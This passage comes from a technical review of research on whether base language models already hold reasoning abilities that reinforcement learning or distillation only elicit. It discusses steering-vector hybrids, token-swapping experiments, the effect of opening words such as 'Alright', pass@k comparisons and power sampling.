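Venhoff and colleagues emphasize the last step. Category vectors helped only when they were fitted and the thinking model's activations selected them. Choosing the categories at random lowered the hybrid's score by 6.6 points, to about what it would have been without any category vectors. With 500 problems, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so it is good evidence that the choice of category matters.

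But the general vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, and it carries no information about which mechanism to use. To find out what it did, the team compared 500 pairs of answers written with and without it. Without the vector, the base model tended to write a bare numbered outline and jump to formulas, sometimes leaving out context or checks. With it, the model restated the problem, explained its reasons, recalled relevant theorems and verified intermediate results.

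This supports the view that the base model already had the ability, because pushing it towards fuller explanations was enough for it to solve another 67 of the 500 problems. It gives less support to the view that training teaches the model when to use each mechanism, because most of the gain came from a change that stayed the same throughout the answer. None of the ablations was designed to remove the thinking model's choice among candidate words, so that choice may also have contributed to the gain.

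In this hybrid, 87% of the steered tokens on MATH500 fall into four categories: stating equations, presenting conclusions, computing and planning the next step. In the hybrid with the distilled model of the same size, evaluating expressions, starting computations and drawing conclusions account for 77%. That model's categories also included verifying intermediate results, but this was not among the three most used.

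### An attempt at reproduction

*Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'* (Nasvytis, 2025) repeats part of the October experiment with the smallest pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled counterpart. Nasvytis, a PhD student at Stanford, retrained the vectors with the team's code and tested the hybrid on 500 GSM8K problems. Nasvytis graded the answers with a program because the code's default, a language-model judge, would have cost too much. The program failed to recognize some correct answers, so Nasvytis also wrote a more tolerant version.

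| Model | October paper | Reproduction, original program | Reproduction, tolerant program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Thinking | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

The hybrid was 3 points less accurate than the base model in the October paper, and 14.6 or 19 points less accurate in the reproduction, depending on the program. Nasvytis suspects a problem with the grading, and the hybrid's answers did use unusual formats. The settings may also have contributed. With its narrow settings, the team's own hybrid had scored 75.4%, 8.4 points below the base model.

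This pair was a poor test of the main claim because the thinking model was less accurate than its base model, so there was no gap to recover. The reproduction is more useful as a warning about the base model's score, which rose by 12 points when only the grading program changed. The share of the gap recovered depends directly on that score.

### Which abilities the zero-RL hybrids used

None of the category lists for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models includes checking or backtracking, so the success of the zero-RL hybrids isn't evidence that base models can verify and backtrack. The list for the largest model consists mainly of recalling facts and formulas, stating given information, organizing the solution into steps, and calculating. The closest category is "Evaluating Options", in which the model weighs possible interpretations or answers, as in "But this scenario is less likely".

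The lists for all four distilled models and QwQ include categories for checking, or at least for openers such as "wait" and "let me think". The smallest distilled model's list, for example, has "Reevaluation Signals" and "Validating reasoning steps". So the hybrids recovered most of the gap for the thinking models whose lists lack such categories, but little of it for the others.

Open-Reasoner-Zero may still check its work. An autoencoder with 15 features captures whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations, so a rare behavior would end up inside a broader category. A model can also check a result within an ordinary calculation without describing it as a check. But Kou and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model almost never writes "wait", and both this finding and the category lists suggest that the model's strength lies in orderly, complete solutions.

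The 76% is therefore evidence that Qwen2.5 base models can already carry out the ordinary steps of solving a math problem, and that better sequencing makes them much more accurate. It provides little information about whether they can find their own errors. The planted errors in OLMo-2's solutions test that more directly.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is also narrow. One project trained all four models from Qwen2.5 models, and earlier sections gave several reasons to think this family responds unusually well to zero-RL. A pair based on Mistral-Small-24B, in which verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing, would test the claim where it is most likely to fail.

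### Why the distilled hybrids recovered so little

The two kinds of thinking model have similar accuracy at similar sizes, and their categories scored about equally on quality. Venhoff and colleagues infer that the category vectors must be responsible for the difference. They think the vectors work for zero-RL because they trigger steps the base model can already perform, and fail for distillation because R1's demonstrations taught steps it can't. The paper's plain-language summary says that the failure with distilled models "means that training had taught them genuinely new skills".

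The main text says, more cautiously, that low recovery suggests the model learned "something our construction cannot represent". That could be new skills, or it could be one of several less interesting things.

Style is one of them. A zero-RL model learns from its own samples, so its text usually stays fairly close to the base model's, while a distilled model has learned R1's chatty style. Many of the disagreements between a distilled model and its base model may therefore concern phrasing. A handful of fixed vectors may not be enough to imitate R1's phrasing and help with the mathematics at the same time, which would also produce the higher loss. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model has only five categories, and one of them covers every pause, hesitation and change of subject.

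Length is another possible explanation. R1's traces are long, and the July evaluation capped answers at 2,048 tokens. In October, the hybrid with the distilled 14-billion-parameter model averaged 1,637 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 300 for the hybrid with QwQ. If the July hybrids for distilled models wrote answers of similar length, many would have hit the limit before reaching a result. The limit also left little room for a model to fail, backtrack and try something else, which is where distilled models might have gained the most from their base models' existing abilities.

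Recovery rose with size, from almost nothing for the two smallest distilled models to 15–20% for the two largest. Larger base models may be able to perform more of the steps that R1 demonstrates. Steering may also disrupt them less, as Venhoff and colleagues suggested in October when the smaller models did badly.

None of this makes the authors' interpretation unlikely, and Park and colleagues' results for attention heads support it. But one method's failure to match a distilled model's accuracy is weak evidence that the distilled model has new skills. A stronger test would rewrite R1's traces in the base model's style, train a distilled model on them, and check whether the hybrid still failed to match that model's accuracy.

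### Whether the vectors reveal an ability or add one

The vectors are optimized to make the base model produce a thinking model's words, so they may supply an ability rather than uncover one. Venhoff and colleagues respond that the hybrid has only 5 to 15 vectors and uses them on a small fraction of tokens, so it "cannot succeed by memorizing outputs". The October version makes the same argument and adds that so few vectors can't contain the right words for hundreds of different problems.

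This is convincing as an argument about the vectors. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each vector has 1,536 numbers, so 15 of them have about 23,000. The vector for calculation is the same whether the problem is about notebooks or triangles. It can push the base model towards calculating, but the later layers have to determine what to calculate and how. A small change can in principle teach a model a new procedure, as with the rank-1 adapters, but a fixed vector has far less capacity to encode one than a network of adapters does.

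The distilled pairs are further evidence that fitting vectors to a better model's words is not enough to add mathematical ability. They went through the same fitting procedure, with thinking models that were just as accurate, but their hybrids recovered little.

The argument is weaker for the other source of help. At every step, the thinking model reads the problem and the solution so far, and the hybrid receives a problem-specific signal whenever the two models disagree. In a 1,000-token answer with 100 steered tokens and 15 categories, the choice of categories can carry up to about 390 bits of information and the choice of positions about 470 more. A whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. The small number of vectors therefore doesn't tightly limit how much the thinking model contributes, although nothing suggests that the hybrid transmits answers this way, and fixed vectors would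 encode digits poorly.

More plausibly, the thinking model helps in a simpler way, by working partly as an error detector. When the base model is about to write a wrong number, a more accurate model will often predict a different one, and the hybrid then steers the base model and has it predict again. When the base model is about to write the right number, the thinking model usually predicts the same one, and the hybrid does not steer.

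This could matter a lot over a whole solution. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will solve the problem 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. If the thinking model flags every error and the second prediction is right half the time, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole solution about 77% of the time. That is an 18-point gain, even though the base model is no better at choosing when to plan, calculate or check.

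In Venhoff and colleagues' terms, this help counts as "knowing when", because the thinking model supplies only a signal and a category. But noticing a wrong step is also part of knowing how to verify. The hybrid can't separate these two contributions, because it uses the same disagreement signal for an arithmetic slip, a premature conclusion and a harmless difference in wording.

One useful change to the experiment would be to remove the vectors and use only the disagreement signal, with the base model writing its second choice whenever its first differs from the thinking model's. If accuracy rose nearly as much, the categories would matter less than the disagreement signal. Another would be to train a small classifier to choose the category and timing from the base model's activations alone, and then switch off the thinking model. If that hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the base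 model would already have had both the ability to act and the information about when to do so, and reinforcement learning would only have had to connect them.

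## Replacing a few of the base model's words

In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the thinking model writes none of the answer, but other researchers let a trained model write a few tokens. The base model and the trained model receive the same problem and partial answer, and each assigns probabilities to the next token. The answer uses the base model's token at most positions and the trained model's token at a few positions selected by a rule. After a substitution, the base model continues from text that includes the trained model's token, so one substitution can change everything after it.

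If replacing a few of a base model's tokens with another model's makes it much better at solving problems, the base model must have been able to write the rest of each solution. What this shows about training depends on which model supplies the tokens. Tokens from a model trained from the same base can show what that training added, but tokens from a larger model also carry knowledge that the smaller one may never have had.

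### Swapping tokens in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by zero-RL, one from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and one trained with DAPO. It measured how much each trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at each position in the trained model's answers. There was almost no difference at more than 98% of positions for the SimpleRL model and more than 83% for the DAPO model. Fine-tuning the same base model on example solutions changed the probabilities at far more positions.

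The team then swapped tokens wherever the difference exceeded a threshold. In one experiment, the base model generated the answer, with the trained model's tokens substituted at those points. A second experiment reversed the roles. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Trained model | Direction of the swap | Accuracy before and after | Tokens changed per answer |
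|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 8.2% → above 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 25.5% → below 8.3% | 29 (5%) |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 8.2% → above 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 44.8% → below 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |

Using about 30 of the base model's tokens per answer was enough to erase the SimpleRL model's gains. Most of these tokens were reasonable continuations, and a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the SimpleRL model's own.

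### What the design guarantees

Some of this recovery is built into the method. If a rule swaps tokens wherever two models differ, the mixture can't differ much from the model that supplies the tokens. Meng and colleagues prove this for a rule that uses KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(mixture, trained model) ≤ ε × N

Here ε is the threshold for a swap and N is the average number of tokens the base model writes on its own. As ε approaches zero, the mixture turns into the trained model.

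In the main substitution experiment of *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, both models always used their most probable token, and the trained model's token replaced the base model's wherever the two differed. This procedure reproduces the trained model's answer word for word, whatever the training did, so the mixture's exact match with the trained model's accuracy isn't evidence about reasoning.

The small number of swaps is more informative, but the 96% agreement on tokens may overstate how much of the reasoning the models share. Much of a mathematical solution is easy to predict, because any competent model will finish a half-written word, close a bracket or copy a number from the line above.

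Limiting the number of swaps gives better evidence. Meng and colleagues stopped swapping tokens after a fixed number and let the base model finish alone. The first few swaps already raised accuracy, and it kept rising gradually as they allowed more. The design doesn't guarantee that result, since the base model could have returned to its old mistakes once the swaps stopped.

The borrowed tokens also usually ranked high among the base model's own choices. Where the two models differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports that, in four pairs of models, the base model ranked that choice just over two on average.

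But a series of plausible choices can be very improbable as a whole. If the base model gave each of 38 borrowed tokens a probability of 30%, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. It might still solve the problem, because many other routes lead to a correct answer. But saying that the base model "could already do this" because each token was in its top three uses "could" in a weak sense.

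### Choosing the positions

Members of the same Alibaba team compared rules for choosing positions in a follow-up, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The best one looks at the token the base model has just sampled:

Δ log p = log(trained model's probability) − log(base model's probability)

If the base model gives its token a probability of 40% and the trained model gives it 2%, the result is log(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3. The rule replaces tokens with strongly negative values. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024. Rules based on the overall difference between the models, or on the base model's uncertainty, needed more replacements, and random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly.

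Like the disagreement signal in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, this rule may partly detect errors, since some of the tokens it replaces could be mistakes that the base model would avoid in most of its own samples.

Huang and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning changes so few positions. The size of the update at a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. With the same advantage, a token at 1% gets an update 99 times as large as one at 99%. In a training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they prevented the model from sampling its least likely tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each position. Accuracy improved much less than in an ordinary run. Reinforcement learning evidently depends on the base model's rare choices, which fits the earlier account of how reward can spread an uncommon behavior.

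### Help from a larger model

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, replaced a few of Qwen3-0.6B-Base's tokens with tokens from a much stronger model, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B. The stronger model has about 13 times as many parameters and was not trained from the smaller one. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement between the two models. The largest disagreements clustered about 5% of the way through an answer, where a model often chooses its approach.

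The table gives averages over six sets of math problems, with eight answers per problem.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| With 25% of tokens replaced at random | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| With only early tokens replaced, 25% in all | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| With 4% replaced, where the models disagree most | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| With 13% replaced, where the models disagree most | 52.4% | 80.0% |
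| With 8% replaced, where the base model is most uncertain | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking version | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking version | 78.1% | 87.3% |

The choice of positions matters, since replacing 4% of tokens in the right places helped more than replacing 25% at random. The paper's headline figure of 91% is the share of the gap recovered in pass@8, and the same intervention recovered only 53% of the gap in accuracy. Both figures measure the gap to the small thinking model, although the replacement tokens came from the large one. With 13% of tokens replaced, the mixture beat the small thinking model, so this experiment can't show what reasoning training adds to a model of that size.

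Some of the gain probably came from keeping the base model's answers coherent. On GSM8K, the base model solved 29.9% of problems in a single attempt but 82% in at least one of eight attempts. In a printed example about a soccer match, it gets 42 goals, then 13.5, and repeats itself indefinitely. With borrowed tokens such as "Hmm" and "Wait", it interprets an ambiguous sentence correctly and gets 16.

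Shen and colleagues conclude that the helper mainly supplies planning. Planning words made up 33.3% of the borrowed tokens they could classify, compared with 1.9% in the base model's ordinary text. Their classifier recognizes only arithmetic symbols and a list of planning words, so planning words could be a much smaller share of everything the helper wrote. The list includes "so", "if", "but" and "what" as well as "wait" and "verify".

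They also tested base Llama-3.1-8B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from it. Replacing 3% of tokens raised accuracy from 4.6% to only 12.0%, but replacing 20% raised it to 55.4%, close to the distilled model's 64.8%. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid had recovered almost nothing with the same two models. Their steering vectors could only push the base model towards a kind of step, whereas a replacement token gives it the actual word. Replacing 20% of tokens is a lot of help, but the base model can apparently continue a distilled model's reasoning when it gets enough of the words.

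### Qwen3-4B on competition problems

The most detailed study of this kind, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), compares Qwen3-4B-Base with the same model after zero-RL training with GRPO. Both models were tested on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem. The base model solved 10.00% and the trained model 19.32%.

Their mixture follows a simple procedure at each token:

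1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far.
2. If their most probable next tokens differ, the mixture writes the trained model's.
3. If they agree, the base model samples a token as usual, which may not be its most probable one.

The mixture solved 18.44% of the problems, so it recovered (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00), or 90.5%, of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but that was about 250 tokens per answer. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

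Much of this recovery is again built into the method, so the study is more useful for the way it takes the mixture apart.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the base model could do as well without having any words replaced. They used power sampling, which favors whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for always choosing the most probable token. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most probable token. The share of answers that ended without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered its scores. Within that limit, power sampling did not reproduce the gain from training.

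They then tested parts of the mixture separately:

| What the team changed in the base model's answers | Accuracy | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Started them with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Started them with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% |
| Started them with "Alright", then used the base model's own top token where the top choices differed | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Used the trained model's top token where the top choices differed | 18.44% | 43.33% |
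| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| *Trained model, for comparison* | 19.32% | 40.00% |

### The effect of the first word

Every answer from the mixture began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. That word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The figure is imprecise because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs, and adding the trained model's next two tokens, a comma and "I", gave a lower score.

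"Alright" may help partly by getting the base model to start answering. In 42.8% of cases it replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of solving the problem. Liu and colleagues had already shown that Qwen base models can lose a lot of accuracy with a template that doesn't suit them.

The first words had a much larger effect in Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They searched for openings that the base model was fairly likely to write, and kept the one after which the model's sampled answers agreed with each other most often. For OLMo-3 7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", two tokens that raised accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%. The zero-RL version of the same model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from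 72% to 87%.

The openings did not work just by making answers longer. Some other openings led OLMo-3 to write about twice as much as "Okay" did, but it scored lower with them than with no fixed opening.

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the useful openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in OLMo-3 and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The trained and base models differed most in their first two tokens, and after that they made similar predictions when given the same text. When the team supplied the opening throughout training, further reinforcement learning added little accuracy.

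Wang and colleagues traced the effect to OLMo-3's mid-training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. To test this, they repeated part of mid-training with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout the data. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. Given the same opening, the model trained on unedited data had generated a made-up problem about chicken nuggets.

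"Okay" still worked in the retrained model when the team supplied it, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. When the team also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced short questions, accuracy with that opening fell to 0.2% because the model wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given.

This is stronger evidence than Kou and colleagues' word counts, because the team changed the data and observed the effect. It shows that a base model can learn a way of reasoning from traces and then rarely use it because it seldom starts its answer with the right word. That fits the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use the reasoning it already has, but only in a coarse sense, since the model chooses once, at the start of the answer.

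It is less clear why one word recovered nearly all of the gain from training in this study but only 35% in the other. The difficulty of the problems can't be the whole reason, because the opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to its trained version's level on AIME 2024. Answer length may also matter, since Wang and colleagues allowed up to 31,744 tokens, almost four times as many as Zhang and colleagues did. They also trained their Qwen model for only 300 steps on MATH problems, which may have left a smaller gain for the opening to match.

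### The later words

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the replacements after "Alright" added 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Using the base model's own top token at those positions added only 1.5 points, so the benefit came mainly from the trained model's tokens and much less from avoiding an unlucky sample.

To see what these later words were, the team examined 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts and the mixture had solved at least once. The 38 successful answers contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text:

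| Kind of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary content words, including paraphrases | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining" | 0.5% |

Many of these changes look trivial, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and some may have made no difference. Others supplied part of the solution. In a geometry problem, the trained model changed a side length from 0 to 6. In a game where players can remove one or four tokens, it corrected a 2, which the rules don't allow. The successful answers contain about five changed numbers each, almost as many as the opening words, pause words and "Re" prefixes combined.

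A small share of the replacements can still matter a great deal. One problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model did not reach this answer in any of 16 attempts. In one of the mixture's answers, the total is 118 and the base model would have written a new section header next. The trained model writes "Wait" instead, and the base model then writes most of the check, finding the overlap and subtracting 1.

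Here the base model could verify its result but had not started to. In another problem, the borrowed "Wait" did not lead to a correct answer. Four points on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 form a rhombus centered at the origin, and the mixture's solution places the diagonals along the coordinate axes. After "Wait", the solution continues, "is that necessarily the case?" The diagonals can't lie along the axes, because this hyperbola never meets the y-axis. But the solution keeps them there and ends with 959 instead of 480. The trained model also failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

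### Forcing the model to write "wait"

The base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer, and the trained model about 5.7 times. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a section header right after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%, which suggests that the frequency of the word is not what matters.

Another rule inserted "Wait" wherever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, which gave 6.25% accuracy. This rule often inserted "Wait" repeatedly in the same answer, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Some of those answers may have been failing already, but on problems the base model could otherwise solve, it got 26.8% of answers right when the rule didn't insert "Wait" and 2.0% when it did. Forcing "Wait" after the opening "Alright" reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

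These results fit the view that timing matters, since a header after a formula often marks an ordinary transition, and forcing a pause there can interrupt sound reasoning. They also fit the possibility that the base model is bad at continuing a check unless the text around "Wait" helps it. Two crude rules failed, but a better rule that uses only the base model's activations or probabilities might still work.

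### Knowing where and knowing what

The base model's uncertainty is a good indicator of where training will change its probabilities most. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most. When they compared a marked position with an unmarked one, the base model was less certain at the marked position about 95% of the time. Results from Shen and colleagues support this, since choosing positions by the base model's uncertainty worked very well when a stronger model supplied the words.

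The base model lacked the right token to write there. That seems to reverse the slogan that base models know how to reason and training teaches them when, but recognizing when the next token is uncertain is different from knowing when to check. Several continuations are plausible at an uncertain position, and only some of these positions need a check. Choosing "Wait" over a section header at such a position is a decision about when to check, while choosing 6 over 0 gets a step right. The mixture borrows both kinds of choice, so we can't tell from its 90.5% how much each contributes.

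With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture also solved more problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%), though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Its answers were more varied than the trained model's, with an average of 9.7 distinct openings among 16 answers, compared with 3.2. A mixture of whole answers from the two models had about the same single-attempt accuracy as the first mixture but reached only 61.45%. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful in answers it would rarely write itself.

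Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not run, a more direct test of timing. It would keep only the reflective replacements, at the positions where the trained model made them, and leave every other token to the base model. For comparison, a fixed rule would insert reflective words equally often. If the trained model's replacements recovered most of the 5.2 points and the fixed rule did not, well-timed reflection would explain most of the later gain, and the base model would have carried out the checks itself. If neither did, the content words would probably matter more. Even a clear success would not show how the trained model chose those positions, because it may have had to detect the mistake first.

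## Whether training reaches answers the base model cannot

Researchers can also give the base model more attempts at each problem without changing its output. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training may only have made correct answers more frequent. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts, it is harder to argue that training teaches only when to use existing behaviors.

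### How to measure pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to sample k answers to each problem and count the problems with at least one correct answer, but the result varies a lot between runs. Researchers get a steadier estimate by sampling a larger number of answers, n, counting the correct ones, c, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the 10 answers, and 56 ways to choose three of the 8 wrong ones. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

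When k equals n, the formula gives 1 for any problem with at least one correct sampled answer and 0 for the rest. The value of a pass@k curve at its largest k can therefore depend on a single answer out of a thousand.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters), including several from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the DAPO model and one by Liu and colleagues. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most of the six benchmarks, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested programming and problems with images, using starting models that had already been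 through other training.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model led by nearly 30 points at the first attempt, but that lead disappeared with more attempts. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with Qwen3-4B, whose base and trained versions were almost level at 256 attempts.

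Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

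Accuracy on the training problems quadrupled while pass@256 fell slightly. On the new problems, pass@256 fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 47.5%, but in 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first. Lower variety in the trained model's output explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

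The paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones slightly overstates its data. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models' pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six were slightly ahead of the base model. Short training runs barely changed how many problems the model could solve at all, and longer ones reduced the number.

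Distillation gave a different result. The version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Learning from a stronger model can therefore raise pass@k, which fits other evidence that distillation adds skills.

### Whether the base model would write the same answers

The base model could catch up in total by solving different problems, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

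They then tested how likely the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

One test compared a base model's answers with those of its trained version using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is for a model. Each model wrote 16 answers to two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on its own most predictable answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's distribution already contains all of the trained model's reasoning paths.

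Two problems are too few to support that conclusion, and perplexity is a poor way to find a few decisive words. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token makes the answer 10,000 times less likely than if the model had been certain of it, but it raises perplexity by less than 1%. Most of the words borrowed in token-substitution experiments were more probable than that, but a series of moderately unlikely tokens could be just as hard to detect from perplexity.

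### Lucky answers and rare ones

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A high pass@1024 on AIME by itself is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Luck may also help the base model more than the trained one, because the base model's answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses. They removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. They then read all the correct solutions to the hardest ones. The base model had solved seven of these hard problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the remaining six. For the trained model, they found one for four out of six. On GSM8K, they found valid solutions to 24 of the base model's 25 hardest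 solved problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The programming results are also evidence against luck, since a program is unlikely to pass every test by chance. Luck evidently doesn't explain the whole pattern, although the samples they read by hand were small.

One solution that they print as correct contains both real reflection and luck. The problem concerns 900 residents who all own candy hearts, while 195 own diamond rings, 367 golf clubs and 562 garden spades. Exactly two of these things belong to each of 437 residents, and exactly three to each of 234. The question is how many residents own all four. Base Qwen2.5-7B writes a correct equation for this number, X:

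900 = 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

The base model miscalculates and gets a negative number. It writes that the number of residents can't be negative and tries again. The second attempt ends with 900 = 1924, which it also rejects. It then returns to the original equation and gets 73, which is the right answer, but only because two addition errors cancel out. It adds the four groups and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Without any reinforcement learning, the base model twice rejects an impossible result and starts again, but it needs luck to reach the right answer.

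A sound solution that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can pick it out. A programmer can run tests on all 256 candidates, but a student with a math problem would have one right answer among 255 wrong ones, and a majority vote would choose the most common mistake. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical value.

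Pass@k curves that meet at large k also don't show whether training taught the model when to use a skill or how to use it more reliably. Suppose a solution takes ten steps. A base model that gets each step right 57% of the time will solve the problem about once in 276 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will solve it 60% of the time. The base model would still catch up at large k, even though the whole improvement came from carrying out the steps more reliably.

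### Power sampling

A base model may be able to find some of its better answers without a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, started from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" the base model, making already probable answers more probable. If that is right, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. Their method, power sampling, aims to choose each whole answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability under the base model. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

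Lowering the temperature also favors probable text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to one possible answer, with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two, with probabilities of 30% each. Sharpening only the choice of opening, by raising each opening's probability to the fourth power, gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so the model picks B about 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power instead. A then has a weight of 0.4⁴ and B has 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the model picks A about 61% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete answer.

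Nobody can list every possible answer, so the algorithm approximates this distribution by rewriting:

1. The base model writes up to 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the answer so far, and the base model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm divides the new version's probability by the old one's, each raised to the fourth power, and corrects for how readily the model proposes each version. If the result is at least 1, it keeps the new version. If the result is 0.3, it keeps it 30% of the time.
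4. After ten rewrites, the base model adds the next 192 tokens and the process repeats.

The process produces a single answer without using a reward, training or the correct solution. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
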